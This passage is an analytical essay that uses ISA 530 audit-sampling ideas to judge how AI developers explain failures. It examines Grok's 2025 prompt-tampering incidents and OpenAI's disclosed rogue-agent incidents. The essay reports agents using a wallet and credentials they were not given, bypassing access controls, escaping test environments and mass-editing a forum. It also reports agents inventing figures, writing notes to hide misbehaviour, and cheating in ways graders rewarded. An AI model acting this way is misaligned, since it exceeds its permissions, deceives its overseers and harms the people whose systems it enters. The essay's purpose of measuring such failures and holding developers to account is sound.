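The FRC review of seven firms that work under ISA 530 found no significant deficiencies in their written methods. It did find problems in how teams applied them, based on working papers from eight inspections and on earlier findings. Some of the teams that labelled haphazard samples as random then made potentially inaccurate projections and mistakes in considering bias. Some teams also overestimated the evidence they had from other procedures and tested too few items to reach a conclusion.

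### Why the experiments and the files differ

The experiments suggest that auditors usually isolate an odd error, while the later files suggest that they mostly follow the standards. One reason for the difference is that researchers who study isolation need errors that auditors would be tempted to isolate, whereas most errors in the files that Elder and Allen read were small.

Most of the experiments also took place before PCAOB inspections could have had much effect. Hermanson's result fits the later improvement, since audit teams should project errors more often when their firms give them more structure.

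Files also contain only the reasons auditors chose to write down. One auditor may leave out an error because it seems like a fluke, another because it seems trivial, and both may write "immaterial." The experiments can separate these motives, but their participants don't have a deadline or a client who disagrees.

Neither kind of study shows whether auditors isolate errors too readily. To find out, someone would have to take a set of errors that auditors isolated, recheck the rest of each account, and count how often the same error turned up elsewhere.

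### Grok in May and July 2025

An AI developer has at least as much reason as an auditor to call a failure isolated, because the failure is in its own product. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI twice gave this kind of explanation for failures of Grok, its chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X.

On May 14, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things, such as a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that, at about 3:15 that morning, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every post, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying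 the change had circumvented its code review.

The Grok failure was plausibly contained. An instruction in the prompt would explain why the same subject came up whatever users asked, and the failure began at a known time in a known product. xAI could have tested this explanation by giving Grok the same questions with and without the prompt change. To meet the anomaly test, it would also have needed evidence that the problem didn't occur outside those hours.

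A count would have helped, but xAI's explanation did not include one, and outsiders could not easily make their own. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone deleted many of the replies within hours. Taking such replies down is reasonable as long as the company keeps copies. If it doesn't, an auditor following ISA 530 would have to treat any missing sampled reply as a failure.

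xAI had already given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt. The IAASB's staff reasoned that an anomaly comes from a non-recurring event. The instruction Grok received in May may have been a one-off, but the control that should have stopped unapproved changes had failed twice in about three months. An auditor would record each failure as a deviation and include it in the rate.

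xAI's promised remedies did address the control. It said it would publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. But it left another possible failure unexplained at the time. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had not clarified whether a reply questioning the Holocaust death toll was connected to the May change.

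On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." This time xAI gave much more detail, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had restored outdated instructions, and it stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, which remove one part at a time to see which matters, and traced the behaviour to three lines. One of them told Grok to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

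xAI had therefore done much of what the containment test requires. It had named a cause, tested it by experiment and given the period in which it applied. The next step would have been to examine all the replies from those 16 hours, about 2% of the month, and to sample replies from the rest of July. The published explanation gave neither the number of harmful replies nor the total number of replies, so readers could not work out a rate even for the 16 hours.

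The start of the period is also in doubt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek thinks Grok's training, including how it is told to respond, probably contributed. If the weekend change was part of the cause, the period should start several days earlier. xAI's ablations might rule this out, but readers would need to see how often Grok failed with each set of instructions.

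KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the cause of the posts was independent of the underlying language model. This is fair if it means only that the update changed Grok's instructions and not the model, so anyone using the same model without those instructions would have avoided this particular fault. But not every model would praise Hitler when instructed to be engaging. xAI could have tested whether the model contributed by giving other models the same instructions and user posts. If they had refused, that would suggest that Grok's model was part of the cause and that a different prompt might set off the same behaviour.

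### OpenAI's 19 incidents

OpenAI publishes reports of its AI agents' misbehaviour on a page it set up after the Hugging Face break-in. By October 16, 2026, it had described 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI often learned of them late. The four it added that week all happened in June, and it did not know about three of them until August or September.

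OpenAI published its first six incident reports in September under a new disclosure framework, which Forlini (2026) describes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. The table gives examples from both groups.

| What the model did | How often, according to the reports |
|---|---|
| Wrote notes telling itself not to be subservient | 27 times |
| Wrote notes telling itself to hide mistakes or misbehaviour | "Many" times |
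| Uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a source | Multiple times |
| Made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had not been given | One case, in June |
| Bypassed a government website's access controls to download hospital data | One case, in June |

The figure of 27 has no denominator. If the model had 100,000 chances to write such a note during training, the rate would be 0.027%. With 100 million chances, it would be a thousand times lower. An OpenAI researcher called the behaviour relatively infrequent, so the company presumably has some idea of the number of chances.

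In OpenAI's defence, it found most of these incidents through targeted searches, and auditors aren't supposed to project from those either. A rate based on whatever its monitors and reviews happened to catch would have been misleading. But OpenAI could still have reported how many runs it searched and how. Its stated fixes include extending monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic, which implies that some of that traffic was unmonitored. Failures there had little chance of appearing among the 19 incidents. Now that monitoring covers all of this traffic, OpenAI could publish the total number of runs, how many were flagged, and an estimate of how many failures the monitor misses.

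Other counts confirm that the 19 incidents are not the full extent of the problem. Nolan reports that outside researchers found the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). TechSpot reports that by September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents (*OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). These figures are consistent with the 19, because one incident can affect many organisations, but the total depends heavily on whether one counts incidents, websites or organisations.

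### Would the agent incidents count as anomalies?

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI carried out a review that looked for the same problem elsewhere, which is the kind of additional procedure that paragraph 13 of ISA 530 calls for. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that the review found more cases in which agents had got out of their intended test environment. After that result, an auditor could no longer have treated the break-in as an anomaly.

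The cryptocurrency case would fail the test too. The model found the wallet's details in public and reasoned that it could use the funds because they were "effectively abandoned." The same reasoning could justify using any password that someone had left exposed. In another of the reports, a model looking for earnings figures in a California county used exposed credentials without permission, then invented the figures when it still couldn't find them. The tasks were different, but the failures look like the same kind.

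In the hospital case, the model repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical and then carried on. The automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argued that OpenAI's agents had probably been rewarded for successful cheating in earlier training, which made them more likely to cheat again. If Bengio is right, OpenAI can't treat the cheating as confined to one website or one test.

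According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI and Anthropic have put much of the blame for their incidents on operational mistakes that gave agents internet access and on tasks that were too difficult or impossible. Both explanations are reasonable. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, but many agents need the internet in ordinary use, so the block doesn't limit the behaviour after release.

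The explanation about impossible tasks would be easier to test. OpenAI could give the agents matched sets of possible and impossible tasks and compare how often they misbehave. If the agents misbehaved only on the impossible tasks, OpenAI would know the boundary of the failure, but it would be hard to apply in practice because users set impossible tasks without realising it.

A developer and an auditor can treat a repeated failure very differently. OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company did not disclose this because the incident was similar to ones it had already shared. An auditor would have to count it, because a second error like the first is evidence that the first was not an anomaly. The similarity might still be a sensible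 reason not to publish another long description of the same behaviour.

OpenAI also pointed out that the industry had no standard for what to disclose, and it is trying to supply one with its new framework. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can choose which incidents to leave out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers keep records of their agents, including the tools the agents used and their written reasoning, and give them to investigators on request. An outsider could use these records to check whether a claimed cause fits the failure. To check that the cause is contained, the outsider would also need records of runs where nobody had noticed anything wrong.
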